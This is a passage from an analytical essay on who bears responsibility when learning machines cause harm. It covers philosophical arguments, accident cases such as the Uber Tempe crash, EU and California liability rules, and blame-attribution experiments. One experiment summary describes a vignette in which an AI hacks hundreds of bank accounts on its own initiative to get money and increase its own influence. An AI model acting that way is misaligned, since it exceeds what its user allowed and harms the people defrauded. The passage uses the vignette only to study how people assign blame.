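Lauwaert and Oimann compare the user of a learning machine to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure and did not know when it would come. However, he knew he might have one, could weigh that risk against his wish to drive, and got into the car. They conclude that he is responsible, and that the same is true of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or the owner of a driverless car. They also argue that users who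 do not know what could go wrong should have found out.

This reply is consistent with premise 3, that the machine's particular acts are unpredictable. It conflicts with premise 1 in the strict form that Matthias needs, because it requires only control over the decision to use the machine and knowledge of the kinds of harm that might follow. Matthias partly anticipated this reply. He allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but added that there may be no safer alternative, since simpler machines cannot handle tasks such as traffic control. A warehouse does have alternatives, such as using forklifts or keeping people out of the aisles where robots work.

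Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that people are not responsible for everything they knowingly risk. Someone who goes on holiday knows that she might be mugged or that her plane might crash, but neither would be her responsibility. The example is not a close match, because the traveller is risking her own safety and the mugger makes a choice of his own. A healthy, careful driver is a better test. She too knows that drivers sometimes injure cyclists and chooses to drive, but we don't blame her if a cyclist swerves into her path. The driver with epilepsy seems to be blameworthy because he imposed an unreasonable risk on other people.

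The reply therefore justifies blaming the warehouse company if it sent a poorly tested robot into bays where people walked, but not if the testing was thorough, the aisles were closed and the robot was safer than the forklift it replaced. Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm. The example of the careful driver suggests that it also remains where people could foresee the harm but the risk was worth taking. That part of the gap exists with ordinary machines too, since even well-maintained brakes occasionally fail.

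The philosophers Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call such harms accidents, provided the machine's overall risk is tolerably low. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke answer that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than his colleagues is still responsible when he does something wrong. Unlike an employee, however, a classifier can make errors but cannot commit a moral wrong.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would assign responsibility before the machine starts work. In their view, someone has a right to act freely in society only if they respect the same right in others and can be blamed for violating it. A machine can do neither, so it can act only on a right that its user lends it, and the user is responsible for what it does. Their proposal also denies premise 1 and would leave no gap. In the warehouse, the user would presumably be the company. But the proposal closes the gap by allowing users who took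 every care to be blamed, which is the unfairness Matthias wanted to avoid.

### Paying without being to blame

Marino and Tamburrini separate moral from legal responsibility, which Matthias mostly treats together. They accept that moral blame requires control, but point out that the law has long made people pay for damage they did not control. Parents can be liable for what their children do, owners for their pets, and employers for their employees, even when no clear chain of causes leads back to them. On this approach, society has to decide which kinds of damage from learning robots it can accept and who should pay for them.

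This denies premise 1 for liability only, so even if it succeeds, the gap in moral blame stays as wide as it was.

### Tracking and tracing

Another way to resist Matthias is to ask what control consists of. Many scholars and policy-makers have called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without explaining in detail what it means. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person can have such control without steering the machine or approving each act, and they set two necessary conditions for it.

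The tracking condition requires the machine to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Being right most of the time is not enough. When the robot lowers a pallet into an empty bay, it meets the condition only if it would have held back had someone been there, across a reasonable range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so the classifier had learned to detect snow and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

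Both versions of the pallet robot fail this condition. The reason to check a bay is to avoid hurting anyone, but the programmed robot responded only to height, and the trained robot may have responded to something like upright shapes. A written rule makes such a failure easier to find but does not prevent it.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the machine be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that other people may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

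Tracing fails if these two kinds of understanding belong to different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They consider this a genuine responsibility gap. The warehouse could have one too. An engineer at the manufacturer might know that few training images showed people bending down, but think safety on site is the customer's job. The warehouse manager might agree that it is his job, but believe the robot recognises people in any position.

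On this account, conclusion 4 does not follow from premise 3, because a machine's particular acts can be unpredictable while the machine is still under someone's control. If this is right, the gap covers only machines that fail one of the conditions, and companies can address those failures. A manufacturer can train the site's managers, and a warehouse can give the robots separate aisles, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for driverless cars.

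Even when tracing fails, someone may be to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. The engineer should therefore have mentioned the missing images, and the manager should have asked about them. Nobody is to blame only if both had a good excuse.

The tracing condition also has a weakness. It is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, but as worded it requires only that somebody understand the machine and their own responsibility for it. An employer could train the overseer on the classifier and tell her that she will answer for every pallet. She would then meet the condition, but she might still be unable to prevent mistakes because she has six robots to watch on one screen.

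### Too many responsible people

Kiener denies premise 1 for answerability, so he finds too many responsible people where Matthias finds none. In one of his examples, an engineer designs a driverless car to speed up when the road looks clear, and the owner fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, speeds up and skids. Neither person's choice would have caused the crash without the other's. Kiener holds that both must answer for it, and that both would still have to if more testers, designers and regulators were involved. But he would excuse someone whose faulty back-up system would have caused a crash if something else had not caused it first.

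This abundance creates a dilemma, because we cannot in practice hold everyone responsible, and picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for somebody to volunteer to be held responsible. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Kiener asked whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by declaring that they do. Critics object that a declaration cannot create responsibility where none existed. He now replies that it does not have to, because the volunteer was already answerable and is only permitting others to single her out.

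Kiener's reply does not close the gap in blame, but he doubts that the gap matters. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and nobody calls this a responsibility gap, because a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and absent. He argues that once we have a fair and workable practice of making people answer, it is unclear why we would also need blame, except where an inquiry finds fault. This is a reasonable challenge to Matthias, but such a practice would first have to overcome Kiener's own dilemma. Danaher's work also suggests that an explanation will not satisfy everyone who wants somebody punished.

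Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces to either the problem of many hands or the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group, depending on how one understands the agency of AI.

### Gaps that may not matter

The philosopher Peter Königs grants that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks we need not worry much about them. According to Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), Königs holds that anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm is still to blame, however autonomous the machine was. A gap can therefore arise only if nobody was careless or malicious, which limits how often conclusion 4 applies, and Königs denies that the remaining cases are troubling. His view also answers part of the worry that people will stop taking care once nobody is responsible, since only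 careful people escape blame.

Champagne objects that the position contradicts itself. He argues that a responsibility gap is by definition a problem, just as a calamity by definition bothers someone. Königs anticipated this objection and said that if the term implies a problem, he would deny that there are any gaps. This part of the dispute is therefore mostly about how to define "responsibility gap".

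Champagne's other objection is stronger. He argues that the maker of a truly autonomous robot has no say in its particular decisions, so we cannot trace the harm to the maker's negligence, and any pressure on companies must come before they release such robots. But he also says that nobody has yet built a robot that can make its own decisions. The trained pallet robot may have misjudged the bay because someone collected too few pictures of people bending down, which would connect the harm to the maker's conduct in an ordinary way. Königs's view holds up for machines like this one. If a company released the kind of robot Champagne has in mind, the release itself might be careless.

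Lauwaert and Oimann also doubt that a gap would be a moral disaster. We hold people responsible partly to prevent the same thing from happening again, and a programmer may be able to do that by correcting the system, without anyone being punished. We also do it to affirm the victim's worth, which a community can do in other ways, for example with a funeral. Both points are fair, but the programmer will correct the system only if somebody gives her the time and a reason, and a funeral does not tell the family what happened.

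### Being responsible and holding someone responsible

The responsibility gap may be several problems, which is how Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat it in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

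Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace the lack of progress to an older disagreement. Many philosophers think people are responsible because they have certain capacities, such as knowledge and control, and that resentment and blame are at best a good guide to who has them. Others, following Peter Strawson, think our practices of resenting, blaming and praising are what make people responsible. Matthias's premise 1 is about capacities. Oimann and Tollon found no author who believed in the gap and also based responsibility on practices. That makes sense, because practices can change to take account of new machines.

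But a practice can be mistaken. Oimann and Tollon point out that if most people began to hold young children morally responsible, it would be absurd to conclude that the children really were. Strawson's followers usually reply that a reaction must also be fitting. A warehouse may have a practice of always blaming whoever was at the screen, but its managers would still have to show that the blame was fitting.

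## The view that the organisation should answer, not the worker who was watching

When an automated system fails, people often blame the worker who was at the screen. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this worker to the front of a car, which folds up in a crash to protect the driver. The person closest to the system takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, and this protects the system's reputation. Elish says that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

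Her argument supports the view that the organisation behind a machine should answer for its mistakes.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. Then a relief valve opened and jammed, letting cooling water drain out. The back-up supply couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

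The operators had no direct reading of the water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. Even so, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a headline two weeks later. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

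Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automatic system handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, the wrong response to a stall. As the plane tilted further, the computer began to treat its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the warning started again. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, mainly monitoring the systems. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this plane. American news outlets mostly led with the pilots' confusion.

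Elish gives several reasons why blame ends up with the nearest human. News reports appear within days, while an investigation can take months or years. Regulations can also direct blame at that person. A US rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard and only the pilot can have failed. A warehouse robot would raise the same problem if its certificate assumed that an alert overseer was always watching.

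This doesn't happen after every accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in its headline. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and that the accidents became public almost two years after the first one, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, by contrast, the operators knew something was wrong, and much of the equipment worked as its designers intended.

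Elish picked her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. Flight 447 also fits the pattern imperfectly. She accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. They did make a mistake, although the confusing warnings and their lack of practice help to excuse it.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel as a human on the loop, there to watch the software and take over in an emergency. Elish writes that television stations replayed footage of the safety driver looking down into her lap. Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she had not ruled out charges against the driver.

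The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to reach its conclusions. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds before the impact from the car's data and inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the safety driver did |
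|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classed her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 | Classed her as an unknown object that was standing still | Kept looking down |
| 4.2 | Classed her as a vehicle again | Kept looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Kept looking down |
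| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle directly ahead, registered an emergency and held off braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
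| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

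Uber's engineers deliberately included the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, its own system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

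The safety driver also behaved badly. She streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip, against company rules, and spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records contradicted this. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

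Uber's testing unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience in safety management. Supervisors rarely checked recordings from the driver-facing cameras, but when they did, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year, so the company knew about the problem. About five months before the crash, the company cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its instructors trained drivers to watch for jaywalkers, but the software's design didn't account for jaywalkers.

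The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, but many readers will take the order of these findings as a ranking of blame.

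Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The only person charged was the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whom a grand jury indicted for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

The driver had time to prevent the death and was breaking a rule she knew, so she was not just a crumple zone and seems to meet the conditions for blame that Porter and colleagues set out. But Uber could also have foreseen the danger and acted differently. If Baum and colleagues are right that one party's responsibility does not reduce another's, her guilt was no reason to treat the company more leniently.

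Uber was also the only party that could make the necessary changes, even though a more attentive driver could have saved Herzberg. After the crash it changed the software to remember an object's path even when its classification changed, and to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere. It removed the one-second delay, put a second employee back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

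### Making the firm liable

Proponents of this view would place liability on the firm that designs the machine, uses it and profits from it. The firm can change the machine or the job, and it usually holds the records needed to explain an accident. It can also insure itself and spread the cost over its customers. An overseer on an hourly wage can do very little of this.

In Tempe, one company wrote the software, ran the tests and employed the driver. In the warehouse, different firms do these jobs, so lawmakers have to decide which one should pay the injured worker.

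The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products released from 9 December 2026, mainly holds the manufacturer liable. It replaces a 1985 directive that already let injured people claim without proving carelessness. An injured worker would still need to prove that the robot was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but the new directive makes this easier in several ways.

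It states that software is a product, whether it comes inside a machine or runs in the cloud. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after release. A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates that the manufacturer still controls.

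A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after the court has ordered it to;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use.

Another presumption applies to technically complex cases. If the defect or its role in the accident would be excessively difficult to prove, even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

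This last presumption could be the most useful for a worker injured by the trained robot. An expert could run the classifier on pictures of people bending down and count how often it classed the bay as clear. The manufacturer might reply that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive keeps this defence, though member states may restrict it. It would probably fail here, because engineers have long known that classifiers do badly on situations rare in their training data.

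The directive also requires the manufacturer to compensate the victim in full when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause an injury. The manufacturer therefore can't pay the injured worker less because the overseer was looking at a different robot, although it may be able to recover some of the money from others under national law. The worker could receive less if he was careless in stepping into the bay.

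This is good protection against a moral crumple zone, but only where the manufacturer is concerned. The warehouse company would not be liable under the directive unless it had substantially modified the robot. If the problem was that the company gave one person six robots to watch, the worker would have to rely on national law, such as a negligence claim or insurance for workplace accidents. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier, including claims against deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

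The directive also excludes purely financial losses. A European passenger misled about a fare by an airline's chatbot, as Jake Moffatt was, could not use the directive to get his money back.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. People generally cannot rely on a directive itself when they sue a private company, so someone injured in a country that missed the deadline might have to bring the claim under older national rules. A court would have to interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as it could.

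### A traffic ticket for a company

California had to solve a smaller version of the same problem. In 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo robotaxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and spoke to a company representative through the car's speakers, but they couldn't issue a ticket. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* quotes the police department's explanation that "our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". Parking tickets go to the registered owner, but citations for moving violations had to go to a licensed person, and the car had no driver.

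Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". This reasoning holds the organisation responsible for a traffic violation such as an illegal U-turn.

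According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice where the car keeps its registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it as urgent because the car's driving seemed to put people in danger. A manufacturer that fails to do so can lose its permit to operate without a driver.

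Little is certain about what happens after a notice. The DMV told the Los Angeles Times that it would review each incident, decide whether the company had to fix anything, and possibly restrict or suspend the permit if the problem continued. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the rules specify no penalty for a notice. A human driver who made the same U-turn would face a fine and could lose her licence after enough violations. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Popular Science that the notices were an indirect form of enforcement, without fines or licence points.

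The paper prepared for the Assembly also notes that the system depends on companies to report their own violations, because police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice and it is unclear how they could check that it arrived. A simple remedy would be for officers to send the notice to both the company and the DMV.

The California DMV collects the notices, among other information, under its new rules. It does not seem to have published a count by early December 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the notices change how the cars drive. State Senator Dave Cortese, who wants stricter rules, told CBS News in *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* that the notices may not make a dramatic difference in the short term.

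### When doctors and an algorithm disagree

In the cases discussed so far, the person watching missed the machine's mistake or made it worse. A worker can also notice a mistake but be unable to act on it because her employer prefers the machine's answer. A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth alleges something like this.

The case concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing facility or at home after leaving hospital. The estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used these estimates to stop paying for care that the patients' doctors considered necessary, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the program's predictions. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is only a guide and that its medical directors make the coverage decisions.

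The plaintiffs put the program's error rate at over 90%, the share of denials they say were reversed on appeal. But very few patients appeal, and those who do may well have the strongest cases, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. It could still be high enough to matter a great deal, since many patients who did not appeal may have been too ill to.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The contract claim relies on policy documents saying that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A court could therefore hold the company to its promise without determining which employee was careless or how the program reached its estimates.

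The lawsuit shows why it is not enough to ask whether a person approved the decision. If the allegations are true, the employees who signed the denials were not free to disagree, and it would be unfair to blame only them. If UnitedHealth is right, a doctor made each decision and should be able to give reasons for it. In both cases, the patient's family can reasonably expect the company to explain who decided and why.

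### Fines as a cost of doing business

One objection to holding firms responsible is that a rich firm can pay its fines and carry on. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. The fines came to nearly a million dollars, but Waymo was giving over a million rides a month in California by September 2025, so they cost the company roughly five cents a ride (somewhat more if one counts only the rides in San Francisco). Tickets rose along with rides, and there is little sign that the fines changed where the cars stopped.

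One reply is to make the penalty larger. Another is to restrict what the company may do, which is harder to treat as an expense. California's DMV used to have only one real sanction, suspending or revoking a permit, and it used this against just two companies. One was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The California State Assembly paper says that Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors stopped funding the service about a year later.

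Regulators hesitate to use such a severe sanction. Two months before that crash, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency vehicles and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV settled for a voluntary agreement to halve the fleet. Since April 2026 it has been able to order intermediate measures, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a person in the car. In November 2026 it banned Waymo from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Such measures reduce the number of rides a company can offer and give it a reason to fix the fault, because the DMV may lift them once the company shows that it has done so.

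### Firms that cannot pay

The opposite worry concerns small firms. A family business with two delivery robots may not have the money to compensate somebody who is permanently disabled. Holding it liable would then bankrupt the business without fully compensating the victim. Liability might also discourage small firms from using machines that are safer than the alternatives.

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer, and most countries already require it for cars. The insurer pays the victim, and the firm pays a premium that should be higher if its robots injure people often. Insurance weakens the firm's incentive to take care, since the firm no longer bears the whole cost of an accident, but insurers can partly offset this by requiring closed aisles or more overseers.

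The Product Liability Directive also helps, because the victim can claim from the manufacturer, which is often larger than the firm using the machine. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or sometimes from other firms in the supply chain. If none of them can pay, the directive allows but does not require member states to compensate the victim from a public scheme. If a small deployer's own carelessness caused the accident, insurance is probably the only reliable solution.

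This will become more complicated as the industry changes. Walker Smith expects that one company might develop the driving software, another put it in a vehicle and a third buy the vehicles. An injured person should not have to work out which of the three made the mistake before anyone pays. It seems better to let the victim claim the whole amount from any liable firm and leave the firms to divide the cost among themselves.

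### Careless people who escape

One objection to this view is that if the organisation always answers, a driver who watches television at the wheel might receive little punishment. The objection applies equally to executives, such as the manager who decided that one driver was enough. Nobody at Uber above the driver's level faced charges.

Supporters of this view reply that holding the firm liable does not excuse individuals. The firm can pay the victim while a court or a disciplinary hearing considers what each person did. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had dismissed nine of the 18 drivers it caught breaking the phone rule and retrained the other nine. Its mistake was checking so rarely, since regular checks might have stopped Vasquez from using her phone long before she did any harm.

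But a company can also recreate the crumple zone through internal discipline. A warehouse company might pay for the broken foot, dismiss the overseer and give her replacement the same six robots to watch. To justify the dismissal, the company should have to show that the overseer could have prevented the injury in the conditions it gave her. The same inquiry should cover whoever set those conditions.

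## Whom people blame when a machine errs

If the warehouse company dismisses the overseer, her colleagues may think she deserved it, and so might a jury. Psychologists usually study such reactions with vignettes, which are short invented stories about an accident. Participants read a story and rate how much each party is to blame. Other participants read the same story with one detail changed, so a difference in the ratings should be due to that detail.

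The experiments seem to contradict each other. In some, people blame the machine more than the person, in others they blame the person more, and sometimes they blame both about equally. Much of this variation arises because the stories used in the experiments differ in how much the machine decides for itself, whether the person also made a mistake, whether the person could have taken over, and whether a developer is mentioned.

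### How much the machine decided for itself

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a story in which a man named Henry Brown talks to an AI system, which then hacks hundreds of bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses. About 160 people from the UK and the US each read one of three versions. In the first, Brown orders the AI to break into the accounts. In the second, he asks it only to make money quickly, and the AI comes up with the idea of hacking. In the third, he only mentions his political plans, and the AI decides to get money to increase its own influence.

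Another 160 people read stories with the roles swapped, in which the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. All participants rated Brown and the AI separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Average blame for Brown | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown ordered the hacking and the AI obeyed | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
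| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI ordered the hacking and Brown obeyed | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money and Brown chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

People blamed the AI more than Brown when it had chosen the method itself. Whether it had also chosen the goal made no measurable difference. In an earlier run of the second version, 50 participants explained their ratings, mentioning intention or foresight in 26% of their answers, autonomy in 20% and broken norms in 18%.

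Obeying an order reduced the AI's blame much more than Brown's. The AI's blame was more than 25 points lower when it obeyed than when it chose the crime itself, while Brown's was only 7 points lower. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because people see a human as free to refuse. Participants also blamed the AI less for the same choice, giving it 74 points for deciding to hack and Brown 94.

In these stories, however, the AI considers its options and chooses to commit a crime. The pallet robot made no such choice, so people might blame it less than they blamed the AI and look harder for someone else to blame.

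An experiment at North Carolina State University more closely resembles the warehouse case. Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan had 164 people read about tasks that a person and a robot had failed at together. Participants divided the blame among the person, the robot and the surroundings.

Summaries of this experiment disagree about the result. NC State's press release, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, says participants usually blamed the robot if it was autonomous and the person was only monitoring it. The trade magazine *Safety+Health* repeated this in *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved*. But the researchers' abstract, which the university printed below the release, says autonomous robots received "almost as much blame" as the human. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention*, a later paper on people's willingness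 to use robots, also reports that the autonomous robot got less blame than the person.

The abstract is a better guide than the release. Both statements could be true, because the researchers wrote some of the stories to emphasise the robot's part in the failure, and the release may describe only those. But on average, people seem to have blamed the person slightly more than the robot, even when the robot was autonomous. When the robot was not autonomous, they blamed it almost as little as the surroundings.

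In real tasks, too, people seem to respond to a machine's apparent autonomy. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reports that Kim and Hinds found people gave an autonomous robot more blame or credit than a non-autonomous one, even if its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the task. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* summarises what appears to be the same experiment, which used a cooperative manufacturing task. Participants who worked with the more autonomous robot blamed themselves and their group less.

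As machines become more autonomous, people do not always shift blame steadily from the user to the manufacturer. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports a survey in which 48.9% of answers named the surgeon as responsible when the surgeon made all the decisions. When a robot carried out the surgeon's plan and malfunctioned, 63.4% named the manufacturer. But when the robot made most or all of the decisions, the surgeon was again the most common choice, at 39.5%, ahead of the manufacturer at 25.1% and the hospital at 21.3%. The malfunction probably explains the high figure for the manufacturer better than the robot's level of autonomy does.

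### When nobody knows which teammate made the mistake

Carro and Lagnado told their participants exactly who had done what. Investigators sometimes know only that a person and a machine produced a bad result together. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on such cases, with 1,801 people.

In every story, a bank employee processes loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. The employee is the participant in some stories and someone else in others. An audit finds that the team made a mistake but doesn't establish which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility with a slider, on which 50 meant an equal split.

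| Experiment | The team's mistake | Who the employee was | Employee's share when paired with an AI | Employee's share when paired with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Discriminated against applicants | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| 2 (602 people) | Falsified clients' finances | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
| 2 | Put the wrong numbers on files | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3 (296 people) | Lent clients more than they could repay | The participant | 59 | 48 |
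| 4 (601 people) | Discriminated against applicants | The participant | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | Discriminated against applicants | Someone else | 64 | 55 |

In every comparison, participants held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by between 7 and 14 points. (The 14 may be 13, because the paper gives two averages for the falsified finances, 64.6 and 65.6. The lower average makes the difference 13 and fits the paper's other figures better.) The seriousness of the mistake made no clear difference.

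Nyilasy and colleagues find it remarkable that people would take responsibility when they could have blamed a machine. But people took more responsibility only in comparison with the all-human teams. In the first experiment, participants paired with an AI still placed slightly more than half of the responsibility on it.

The proposed explanation is that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human colleague because it works within limits that others have set. Participants in the second experiment rated the employee's autonomy relative to the teammate's at about 70 when the teammate was an AI and 53 when it was a person. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point rise in the employee's responsibility, so more than half of the effect has some other explanation.

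The analysis also can't show that autonomy causes the effect, because Nyilasy and colleagues measured how autonomous the AI seemed but did not vary it. Participants rated responsibility first, so someone who had just put most of the responsibility on the employee might then have described the employee as freer in order to be consistent. A better test would be to describe the same AI to some participants as free to approve loans and to others as bound by strict rules.

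Two other explanations had less support. Participants paired with an AI did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth, so they were probably not taking responsibility to prove that they still mattered. They thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

These results fit better with Carro and Lagnado's than they first seem to. In both sets of experiments, people appear to blame whoever seems to have been free to choose. In the story about Brown, an AI chooses by itself to hack a bank, so people blame the AI. The loan story doesn't describe what the AI decided, and people seem to assume that the employee had the final say.

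### One driver's mistake or two

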